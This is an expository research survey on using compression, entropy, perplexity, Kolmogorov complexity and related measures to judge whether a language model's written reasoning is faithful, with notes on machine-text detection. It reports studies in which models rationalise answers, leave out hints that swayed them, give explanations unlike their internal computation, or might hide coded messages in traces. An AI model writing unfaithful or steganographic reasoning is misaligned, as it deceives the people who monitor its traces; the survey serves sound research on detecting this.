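# Compression, entropy and perplexity as tests of whether a language model's written reasoning is genuine

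## What has to be told apart, and the measures used

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking one token after another. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, because this often improves their answers to problems with several steps. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. People also read traces to find out how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues went through 1,000 recent papers that used traces and estimated that almost a quarter treated them as a way of interpreting the model. This only works if the written steps are the ones that produced the answer, and a reader usually can't tell whether they are.

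Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures information in bits. Anyone with a text and a language model can use it to compute how surprising the text is, how far it compresses, and how much one part of it helps predict another. It is not yet known whether these measures can distinguish a reasoning trace that the model used to reach its answer from one that only looks as if it was used.

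### One question, four traces

Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. It could have come to write this in at least four ways.

The model may be using the written steps to reach its answer. In that case it can't produce 30 until it has written down 169 and 13, and a mistake in either would carry through to the answer. Or the model may have settled on 30 before writing anything, perhaps because the prompt mentions that a professor thinks the answer is 30, and the derivation is a rationalisation. Or the model may have met this triangle so often in training that it recalls 30 as a memorised answer, possibly along with the derivation. Finally, the trace may carry a hidden code (steganography), in which the pattern of choices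 between words such as "so" and "thus" conveys information to a reader who has the key.

All four traces can read the same, and every line in them is correct.

The cases also overlap. A model that recalls the answer 30 and then derives it has both a memorised answer and a rationalisation. Memorisation is also hard to separate sharply from other processes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for near-exact retrieval of a token sequence, which fails when the wording changes much. It uses "comprehension" for learned associations that survive a paraphrase, and "reasoning" for a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what has been found so far. In the paper's example, a model that has seen three school maths problems may still need to search for the answer to a fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may need only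 a practised pattern for the next one, even though it has never seen that exact question.

### What "genuine" can mean in a test

A trace is faithful if its stated steps are the ones that led the model to its answer. Nobody can check this directly, so experimenters test narrower properties. They may test for influence by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes, or for need by removing steps and seeing whether the model still reaches the answer. They may also check whether the written steps match the model's activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to the next token.

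*Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out that influence is easy to confuse with consistency, because a model can take a shortcut from the question to an answer that also happens to follow perfectly from the stated steps. Only an intervention on the steps can show whether they influenced the answer.

How much a model's answer depends on its written steps varies widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) estimated the share of steps the answer depended on at 91% for DeepSeek-R1 on grade-school maths, 74–88% for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks, and close to zero for xAI's Grok-4. A low share can mean that the steps are redundant rather than unused. If a trace contains three independent routes to the answer, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, and the paper interprets the model MiniMax's score of 37% this way. Redundancy is a much less plausible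 explanation for a score near zero, since it would require dozens of parallel routes.

Barez and colleagues cite a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Inside the network, a rough lookup ("something near 36 plus something near 60") ran alongside features for exact addition. When the model was asked how it got the sum, its written explanation gave a different method, which would also have produced the correct answer.

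*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that the usual measures of faithfulness operate on text and behaviour. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) is an exception. It identifies the concepts that are active both when a model answers directly and when it reasons in writing, deletes them from the direct run, and measures how far the probability of the answer drops. Little or no drop suggests that the answer didn't depend on the concepts in the written reasoning.

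### The tests of 2023, and ordinary prompts

Two experiments from 2023 set the pattern for most later work. In one, Turpin and colleagues biased the prompt by reordering its multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the traces argued for the wrong answers without mentioning the ordering.

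Later versions plant a hint, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours option C. The hint always favours an option the model did not choose without it. The experimenter keeps only the cases where the model switches to that option, and counts a trace as faithful if it mentions the hint. Newer reasoning models mention the hint more often, but their rates vary widely with the hint used. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), which tested seven hints, DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint in 0% to 59.4% of its switched answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate never exceeded 6.7%.

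The hint test has a weakness, which is that a trace can leave something out without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran the test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of traces unfaithful. Replacing those same traces with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so some of the "unfaithful" traces were influencing the answer. Repeated sampling also helped to separate omission from concealment. With the professor hint, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 tries, but with hints hidden in metadata or formatting, extra tries made almost no difference. The hint test therefore counts both omission and concealment as unfaithful, in proportions that depend on the hint.

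In the other 2023 experiment, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the trace itself. They sampled 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and made the model answer at once (forced answering). In separate runs, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, replaced the trace with dots, or had another model paraphrase it.

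How often the trace changed the final answer depended heavily on the task. It did so more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, which suggests that the model had its answer to those before it began writing. Replacing the trace with dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone wasn't what helped. Paraphrasing the trace barely changed accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording, at least for that model.

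LogiQA, a set of logic questions, is an exception. Its traces influenced the answer more than those of any other task except AQuA, but they were hardly any use, since accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%.

Lanham and colleagues note that an answer settled early does not prove the trace unfaithful, since the written steps may still describe how the model reached it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) supports this point. Answers that stayed the same with and without a trace came mostly from questions where the model already strongly favored one answer, while unfaithful traces were more common where its preference was weak. Lanham and colleagues also concede a larger problem, which is that they had no independent view of the model's actual reasoning to check any of their tests against.

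Both experiments involved tampering, whereas Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces on prompts with nothing planted in them. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no, and sampled ten responses to each question from 15 models. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model tended to favour yes or no across similar questions, and that tendency favoured the wrong answer on the question with lower accuracy.

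Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked the reverse, it wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning between continents and again answered no, which was wrong. It answered no 198 times out of 200 to one question and 126 times out of 200 to the other.

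| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the rates changed considerably as the researchers cleaned up ambiguous questions (earlier versions gave 3.2–19.6%). A rival explanation for the unfaithful pairs is that rewording a question makes the model recall different facts. This can't explain all of them, because in the median model 18% used consistent facts and switched the argument.

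Each trace in a pair looks fine alone, and the problem shows only when the two are compared, which matters for any statistic meant to detect such traces. Trace length, the simplest statistic, had practically no correlation with unfaithfulness (r = 0.009).

### Measuring text in bits

The basic unit is surprisal. If a model gave probability p to the token that then appeared, the surprisal of that token is −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 costs 3, and a certain token costs nothing. Take four tokens:

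| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Running product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3 | 1/128 |

The total is 7 bits, an average of 1.75 per token. Perplexity is two to the power of that average, here 2^1.75, or about 3.4. On average, the model's uncertainty at each token was equal to that of a choice among about 3.4 equally likely tokens.

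Entropy is the average surprisal of the possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them, so it is a property of a position in the text and not of the token that appears there. If the model gives 90% to one token and 10% to another, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. If the unlikely token appears, its surprisal is 3.32 bits, so a position with low entropy can contain a token with high surprisal.

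Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one thing removes from the uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is what remains of it once Y is known. Suppose a question has four equally likely options, so that the answer holds 2 bits. If the trace leaves a reader certain of the answer, the trace supplied both bits. Unfortunately a rationalisation supplies them too, because traces nearly always name the answer near the end. A high value says nothing about who did the work. (Theorists also have a variant, usable information, that counts only what a reader with limited ability and computing time can extract.)

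Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use these quantities in a fuller account that sets three conditions for a prompt P, a trace C and an answer A. The trace should be sufficient, meaning that H(A|C) is low. It should be complete, meaning that I(P;A|C) is close to zero, so the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the trace is known. A hint that changes the answer without affecting the trace breaks this condition. The trace should also be necessary, meaning that the answer depends causally on it. They call the three conditions logically independent and add that necessity "cannot be read off transcripts alone", so testing it requires altering the trace and observing the effect on the answer.

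A number computed from finished text can't establish that the model used the text, and I think this is the central difficulty for the approach. The number might still track the results of intervening on the text closely enough to be useful, but experiments would have to show that.

Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. The entropy measure ranked the models in the same order. A measure of how far the answer distribution shifts when the model loses access to its trace ranked them in the reverse order. With only two models, a measure has a 50% chance of ranking them correctly by luck, so the entropy measure's success is weak evidence. The other measure's failure is more informative because that measure had seemed sensible.

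### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that compression and prediction are the same problem through arithmetic coding, which turns any predictor into a compressor. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the piece that belongs to the token that actually came. It then divides that piece in the same way for the next token, and so on. For the four tokens above, the final piece has width 1/128, and identifying it takes about 7 binary digits, plus an overhead of at most two. A reader with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text. The compressed size of a text is therefore almost exactly its summed surprisal, and a model that predicts better compresses further.

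The common program gzip instead looks for strings that have already occurred and replaces each repeat with a short pointer to the earlier copy. It has no stored statistics about English or arithmetic. If "7 × 8 = 56" appears once in a trace, gzip has no earlier copy to point to, while a language model will give "56" a probability near 1. If the same sentence appears five times, both methods shorten the repeats.

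Delétang and colleagues compared gzip with Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on a billion bytes of Wikipedia. Gzip reduced the text to 32.3% of its size and Chinchilla reduced it to 8.3%. When the text was split into separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, about the length of a short trace, gzip reduced it only to 48.1%, because a short text contains less repetition. Gzip ratios for traces of different lengths are therefore hard to compare. Gzip's advantage is speed. Nardone and Ferragina (2026) report in *Diffuse to Compress* that general-purpose compressors have up to a million times the throughput of a language model used as a compressor.

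This report defines the compression ratio as compressed size divided by original size, so a lower ratio means more compressible text. *Llamazip* (2025) uses the inverse, which would make Chinchilla's 8.3% a ratio of about 12.

None of these figures includes the size of the compressor itself. For gzip that hardly matters, but when Delétang and colleagues added the size of Chinchilla 70B to its output, the total came to 140 times the original text. Under the principle of minimum description length (MDL), the best explanation is the one that takes the fewest bits, counting both the rule and whatever data the rule leaves unexplained. For example, the 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers fill 113,400 bits when written out at 14 bits each. A program that multiplies needs only a few hundred bits and leaves no product unexplained, so by MDL the program is the better explanation. For three products,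 the list would be shorter. This is the closest information theory comes to distinguishing between remembering answers and working them out, although it applies to the rule and the data together and not to a single trace.

### Scoring a detector, and choosing the model that scores

Any of these measures can serve as a detector if we compute it for each trace and flag the high values (or the low ones). Detectors are usually graded by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three unfaithful traces (the positive cases) score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three faithful ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three faithful scores, and the 0.7 and 0.4 are each higher than two, so the unfaithful trace scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs and the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the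 measure carries information but tends to score positive cases lower than negative ones.

A detector with a good AUROC can still be useless in practice. If 37 of 10,000 traces are unfaithful, the rate that Arcuschin and colleagues found for DeepSeek R1's question pairs, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises about 530 alarms, of which 33 are correct. Its AUROC is still above 0.9. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, reports a related problem. On Reddit posts, one detector had a substantially higher AUROC than another, but the two scored the same on the benchmark's own measure of practical value.

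Every figure in bits also depends on the scoring model, the one whose probabilities go into the sum. If the model that wrote a token gave it a probability of 1/2 and the scoring model gives it 1/8, the token counts as 3 bits instead of 1. The average number of bits per token under the scoring model's probabilities is the cross-entropy, which is never lower than the entropy of the source and can be much higher. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chatbot replies with a language model, then gave the model a small add-on trained on similar text. With the add-on, the same replies compressed to about half their former compressed size.

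Detection results can reverse for the same reason. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) used other models' probabilities to detect ChatGPT text. OPT-125M, a very small model, reached an AUROC of 0.81, while GPT-J-6B, nearly fifty times its size, got 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The effect can also be mild. In *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), replacing the scoring model GPT-Neo with the older GPT-2 raised the false-positive rate by 0.061 but did not change the ranking against the main competing detectors.

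The choice of model to score a reasoning trace depends on what is being tested. To test for memorisation, the natural scorer is the model that wrote the trace, since another model may never have been trained on the text being reproduced. Jia and colleagues deliberately used an outside model for their entropy measure because they wanted to know what information the trace gives an external observer, and scoring it with the model that wrote it would have been circular.

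## Theory: what compressibility can reveal about a computation

The number of bits needed to encode a text depends on what its reader already knows, which makes compression an attractive test of reasoning. If the steps of a trace follow from the question, a reader who has the question and can carry out the steps needs few extra bits to reconstruct the trace. Having the question does not reduce the number of bits needed if the model made the steps up.

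### A coin and 100 instructions

Suppose a coin starts heads up and a model receives 100 instructions, each equally likely to be "flip" or "keep". The model's trace lists the coin's state after each instruction, and the last state is the answer.

All 2^100 possible traces are equally likely to a reader without the instructions, so encoding a correct trace takes 100 bits. A reader who has the instructions can work out every state, so encoding the same trace takes 0 extra bits. This reader also needs the rule for turning instructions into states, but the rule is short and adds the same number of bits for every trace. If the model guessed each state at random, encoding the trace takes 100 bits with or without the instructions.

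| Trace | Bits without the instructions | Bits given the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, computed step by step | 100 | 0 |
| Correct, recalled from training | 100 | 0 |
| Correct, written after the answer was fixed | 100 | 0 |
| Guessed at random | 100 | 100 |
| "Heads" 100 times | about 0 | about 0 |

The better sign that a trace is correct is the drop in its encoded length, from 100 bits to 0, when the reader gets the instructions. This drop is the mutual information between the instructions and the trace. A short encoding given the instructions isn't enough, because a trace that only repeats "heads" has one too.

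The traces in the first three rows are the same 100 words, so any measure that uses only the question and the trace must give all three the same value. Compression can separate correct traces from invented ones, but separating a computed trace from a recalled one requires further evidence, such as probabilities from the model that wrote it.

A mistake can also add only a few bits to a trace's description. Suppose the model slips at step 37 of 100 and then follows the remaining instructions correctly from the wrong state. The last 64 states and the answer are wrong, but a reader with the instructions only needs to know where the slip happened, which takes log₂ 100, or about 7 bits. The number of bits needed to describe a trace given the question depends on how closely the trace follows the rule, and a trace can follow the rule at almost every step and still reach the wrong answer.

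Real traces are also harder to judge because people and models can word the same step in many ways. If the model chooses freely at each step between "now it is tails" and "so the coin shows tails", the choices add 100 bits, even for a reader who has the instructions. A correct trace then takes 200 bits to encode without the instructions and 100 with them. The instructions still reduce the total by 100 bits, but even with them the correct trace now takes as many bits as a guessed trace in terse wording.

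Gzip does not detect the fall, because it only replaces repeated strings and gives frequent characters shorter codes. Neither step can use the fact that "flip" turns heads into tails, so putting the instructions before the trace saves almost nothing, whether the trace is correct or guessed. If the trace repeats each instruction before giving the state, gzip saves bits on the repeated words, but it saves just as many on a guessed trace. A language model can do better, because each state depends only on the previous state and one instruction, and both are in its context.

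### Kolmogorov complexity

The code lengths in the table assume the best possible compressor. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that does this when given y as input. For a correct coin trace, K(trace | instructions) is the length of a short loop, however many instructions there are.

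Most random strings have no description much shorter than themselves. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, there are too few short programs to describe every string, and fewer than one string in 2^c has a program at least c bits shorter than the string. If a 100-bit trace is guessed at random, the chance that it has a program at least 10 bits shorter is therefore less than one in a thousand.

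The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the text. This constant hardly matters for a book, but it may be larger than everything else for a 100-bit trace. In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) criticises a popular way of estimating the complexity of very short strings for ignoring a constant that he puts at well over 100 bits. The complexities it estimates are below about 20 bits.

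No program can compute K for every text. Suppose one could, and was 10,000 bits long. With a few more lines of code, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K is at least a million bits. The extended program would still be little more than 10,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print. Trying every short program to see which ones print a given text also fails, because some programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

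We can approximate K(x) from above by running every program up to a certain length for a limited time, keeping the shortest one that prints x, and then allowing more time. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but as Vitányi explains, nobody can tell in general when it has. Finding a short program that prints a trace therefore proves that the trace has structure, but failing to find one proves very little. For example, the digits of π pass most tests for randomness even though a short program can print them.

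*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much longer a practical compressor's output can be than a short program for the same data. A sequence of 74 numbers takes up 592 bits and contains several regular runs, such as one beginning 110, 113, 116. Gzip did not shorten it. A language model with arithmetic coding needed 416 bits, not counting the size of the model. It used only 2 bits for a number that continued a run but 11 bits for the number that began the next one. A program in a small language designed for such sequences needed 320 bits, including 181 to list the numbers that fit no pattern.

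Vitányi justifies using real compressors to estimate K by assuming that natural data contain mostly regularities that a good compressor can find, and no complicated mathematical constructs such as π. This assumption is reasonable for many kinds of files but much less safe for reasoning traces, which often contain the results of calculations.

### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program and ignores how long it runs. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of running time. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he describes it as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's history. A fossil is deep because it is hard to explain without a long evolution. The matching surfaces of a broken piece of glass share a lot of information, but they are shallow because a single hammer blow explains them.

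The formal definition of depth starts with a computer that runs programs made of random bits. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of coming up, so shorter programs are more likely. A text is "t deep with b bits confidence" if a random program that prints it has less than a 1/2^b chance of finishing within t steps. For b = 10, that chance is less than 1 in 1,024.

Another version of the definition takes the fastest program among those that are close to the shortest. It allows some extra length because a program slightly longer than the shortest may run much faster, as *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) points out. The result can be very sensitive to how much extra length is allowed. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) constructs a sequence of strings for which allowing one extra bit shortens the running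 time by an amount that grows faster than any computable function.

Random strings are shallow, because the most plausible program for one contains the string and prints it. A string of zeros is also shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. The second million digits of π may be deep, although nobody has proved this. They look random, and the known short programs for them take a long time. Bennett also showed that a fast process is unlikely to turn shallow objects into a deep one, which he calls the slow growth law.

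Depth is closer to "work done" than compressed size is, but it doesn't help with the coin example. Without the instructions, a correct trace is a random string and so is shallow. With them, producing the trace takes 100 trivial steps, hardly more than printing it would. Depth becomes informative only when the calculation is long compared with the text and has no shortcut. Even then, the trace may look shallow by itself. Bennett gives the example of a deep string x combined bit by bit with a random string r. The result is almost certainly shallow, and so is r, but the two together are deep because anyone who has both can quickly recover x. A question and its trace could likewise each be shallow alone but deep together.

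Depth depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, so no program can compute depth either. *Feasible Depth* proposes versions of depth for models of computation with limited resources, such as finite-state machines, and proves a slow-growth law for them.

The other obstacle is more serious for traces. A text has the same depth however it was produced, and copying a deep text is quick. A model that has memorised a million digits of π can write them out without calculating anything, and the digits are just as deep. The slow growth law allows this because the model already contained the deep object. Bennett writes that, because any output has many possible programs, "we can make no absolutely certain assertions about how x originated".

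### How much a model can compute without writing

Researchers can also measure depth in the model instead of the text. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask how many operations, each depending on the one before, a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. They calculated upper limits of 4,490 operations for Google's smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest.

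The coin problem needs far fewer sequential steps. Two flips cancel out, so a network can combine the 100 instructions in pairs, then the 50 results in pairs, and so on, reaching the final state after seven rounds. Gemma has more than enough layers to do this without writing any intermediate states, although a trained model may not have learned this method. A correct coin trace is therefore poor evidence that the model needed the trace.

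The argument is stronger for a calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the model's depth allows. If the model gets the answer right, either it passed intermediate results through the tokens it wrote, or it had the answer stored. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as that of the shallowest circuit of simple operations that computes the same function. Because a giant lookup table could replace a much deeper calculation, they require the circuit's size to grow no faster than some fixed power of the network's number of parameters. This limit rules out a table of every possible answer, but not a few memorised answers.

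*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Redwood Research, presents a newer version of the measure and finds that depth has grown slowly across models with public weights. Depth could rise sharply in designs that feed internal activations back into the model in place of words. Sheffield and colleagues also report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. These figures limit how much reasoning a model could leave out of its trace. They don't guarantee that the trace is readable, because Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count a written token as a break in the hidden computation even if later training has made the model's writing hard to follow.

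### Rules, lookup tables and memorisation

MDL gives a more direct way to compare remembering with working out. Its two-part code has total length L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the rule, or hypothesis, H, and L(D|H) is the length of whatever H leaves unexplained in the data D.

Suppose the data are the coin traces for 1,000 different lists of instructions, and the reader already has the lists. A lookup table needs 100,000 bits to store every trace. A program that applies the instructions might take 300 bits and reproduce every trace exactly. With 10,000 lists, the table grows to a million bits and the program stays the same length. With a single list, the table takes 100 bits and is shorter than the program, even if the model computed every state in the trace.

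Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses this difference to define memorisation. A hypothesis achieves genuine compression only if L(H) + L(D|H) is less than L(D), the cost of simply listing the data. A memorising system is what remains at "the limit of zero genuine compression", where the length of the description grows with the number of examples. Most real systems fall somewhere in between, with memorised items alongside general rules. (Freeborn writes about neural networks in general, and leaves language models for separate treatment.)

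Freeborn adds that compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, because a system can compress its data by finding the wrong regularity. Suppose every list in the training data contains 50 flips. The coin then always ends heads up, and the rule "answer heads" compresses all the answers to almost nothing. To catch such cases, Freeborn proposes a robustness test: changing features that shouldn't matter and checking whether the predictions stay correct. For the coin, one could write "turn over" instead of "flip". Testing the rule "answer heads" on a list with an odd number of flips would also expose it, because the coin would end tails up.

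MDL is hard to apply to a language model because H is somewhere in the model's weights, mixed with everything else it has learned. But the idea of a lookup table suggests a test for single traces. If a model has memorised a million coin traces and has to predict one of them without seeing the instructions, the first 20 states are enough to identify the trace, since 2^20 is about a million. The remaining 80 states then take almost no bits to encode, whereas a trace the model has never seen takes the full 100 bits. So the probabilities that the writing model assigns to a trace when it isn't given the question could separate memorised traces from new ones. A low total would show that the model has stored the trace, though it might still have computed the states afresh on this occasion.

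### Information that a limited reader can use

Shannon's theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, who learns nothing more from the trace of a deterministic calculation after seeing its input. The states of the coin follow from the instructions, so the instructions and the trace together have an entropy of 100 bits, the same as the instructions alone. In general, H(f(X)) ≤ H(X) for any deterministic function f. The related data processing inequality, I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y), means that processing X can't increase its mutual information with any other variable Y. Kolmogorov complexity behaves in nearly the same way, since applying f can increase it by at most the length of a program for f plus a constant.

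Finzi and colleagues use the game-playing program AlphaZero to show what this leaves out. AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and games against itself. The rules and training procedure can be described briefly, so by either theory the trained system contains almost no information beyond them. Yet it plays at a superhuman level and takes megabytes to store.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal reader with one who can use only a certain family of predictors, V. They write H_V(Y|X) for the lowest average surprisal about Y that any predictor in the family can achieve when it receives X, and H_V(Y|∅) for the lowest it can achieve with no input. The usable information that X gives about Y is the difference:

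I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise it depends on the reader. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with an RSA public key. A reader with unlimited computing power can recover the text, so the encrypted version has as much Shannon information about, say, the text's topic as the original does. But it has almost no usable information for a person or an ordinary language program, and decrypting it creates a great deal of usable information for them.

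The coin trace shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose a reader can look at no more than 50 items, and let Y be the coin's final state, which has 1 bit of entropy. Whichever 50 instructions the reader looks at, the other 50 are equally likely to leave the coin either way up, so the instructions give 0 bits of usable information about Y. The trace gives 1 bit, because the reader can find Y in its last line. The Shannon information about Y is 1 bit in both cases.

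Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, whereas *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about words, since the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information and need not hold for usable information, which is a different quantity.

Usable information explains how a trace can help a model, but as with mutual information, a high value doesn't show that the trace did help. A reader gets the same 1 bit if the model guesses 99 states and then writes the correct final one. A better comparison uses the writing model itself as the reader and measures how much the trace improves its prediction over the question alone. If the model can already combine the 100 instructions internally, the gain is zero. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography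 With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) instead measures hidden codes by comparing readers who can and can't decode a trace, a difference called the steganographic gap. Other work bounds what a monitor can gain from a trace.

For a limited reader, the order of the text also matters. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard. Suppose a model gives a high probability to the correct factors of a 300-digit product immediately after reading it. No known method could find them that quickly, so the model almost certainly had them stored. Low surprisal can therefore be evidence of recall when the calculation is too hard for the model to do internally. It isn't evidence of recall in the coin example, because each state is easy to compute from the one before.

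### Epiplexity

Usable information measures how much uncertainty a reader can remove, but not how much the reader has to learn to remove it. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", to measure how much has to be learned. They also object that Xu and colleagues' definition of usable information limits the time for making a prediction but not the time for finding a good predictor. Their own time limit, T, covers both.

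The definition is a two-part code with a deadline. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within time T, take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is the average cost of the data under its probabilities. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, S_T. The remaining cost of the data is the time-bounded entropy, H_T. Roughly speaking, S_T is the structure that a reader with this much time can learn, and H_T is what still looks random to that reader.

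For 1,000 correct coin traces with their instructions, S_T is 300 bits, the length of the program, and H_T is zero. For 1,000 guessed traces, S_T is close to zero and H_T is 100,000 bits.

A deterministic process can create information for a reader with limited computing time. A pseudorandom generator, for example, turns a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from a random one. The Shannon entropy of the output is only that of the seed. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for readers limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), the output's apparent randomness, H_T, is nearly its full length, while its learnable structure, S_T, stays close to a constant.

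Other simple processes do create something to learn. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step, based on each cell and its two neighbours. The models had to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. Rules 15, 30 and 54 are almost equally short to write down, but they gave different results. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly, so both H_T and S_T were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so H_T was high and S_T was low. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training went on, and S_T was high.

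Another experiment with rule 54 resembles a model writing a trace. One model predicted the final row directly, while another wrote out the intermediate rows first. With little computing power, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as it learned more of the patterns the rule produces. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, the model that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly did better, and its epiplexity was much lower. Finzi and colleagues think it had probably learned the rule itself and was applying it repeatedly. Writing out the steps let a short program replace a large collection of learned shortcuts.

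Researchers can estimate epiplexity from a model's training curve by adding up the differences between the loss at each step and the final loss. This rough estimate is usually several times larger than the one from a more rigorous method, but the two methods rank data sets by structure in mostly the same order.

Epiplexity describes a whole data set, however, and one trace is far too little data to estimate it. It also depends only on the data and the time limit, so if one model computes 1,000 correct coin traces and another recites the same 1,000 from memory, the two sets have the same epiplexity.

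## Studies of text collections: perplexity and compression in human and machine writing

Researchers have tested perplexity and compression longest as ways to tell text written by a language model from text written by a person. In these studies, the experimenter knows who wrote each text and can easily check a detector's answers, which is rarely possible in studies of reasoning traces. The results also show how well these measures work when the topic, the length of the text or the model changes.

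### Plain perplexity, DetectGPT and Binoculars

The simplest detector runs a text through a scoring model, averages the surprisal of the tokens, and flags the text as machine-written if the average is below a threshold. Models mostly write tokens that they and other models give a high probability, whereas people choose unlikely words more often. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on five models, using each to score its own output. The average AUROC was 0.83 on news articles and 0.95 on stories. On news it fell from 0.86 for GPT-2, the smallest model, to 0.77 for GPT-NeoX, the largest. Average entropy did much worse, with 0.57 on news and 0.38 on stories, where it tended to rank the texts in the wrong order.

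Perplexity depends on the topic as well as the author. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the scoring model gave the reply a perplexity well above the average for human writing. Both words are predictable from the request, but a detector has only the reply, where "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are a surprising pair. Other text has very low perplexity whoever writes it, such as "4, 5, 6" after "1, 2, 3".

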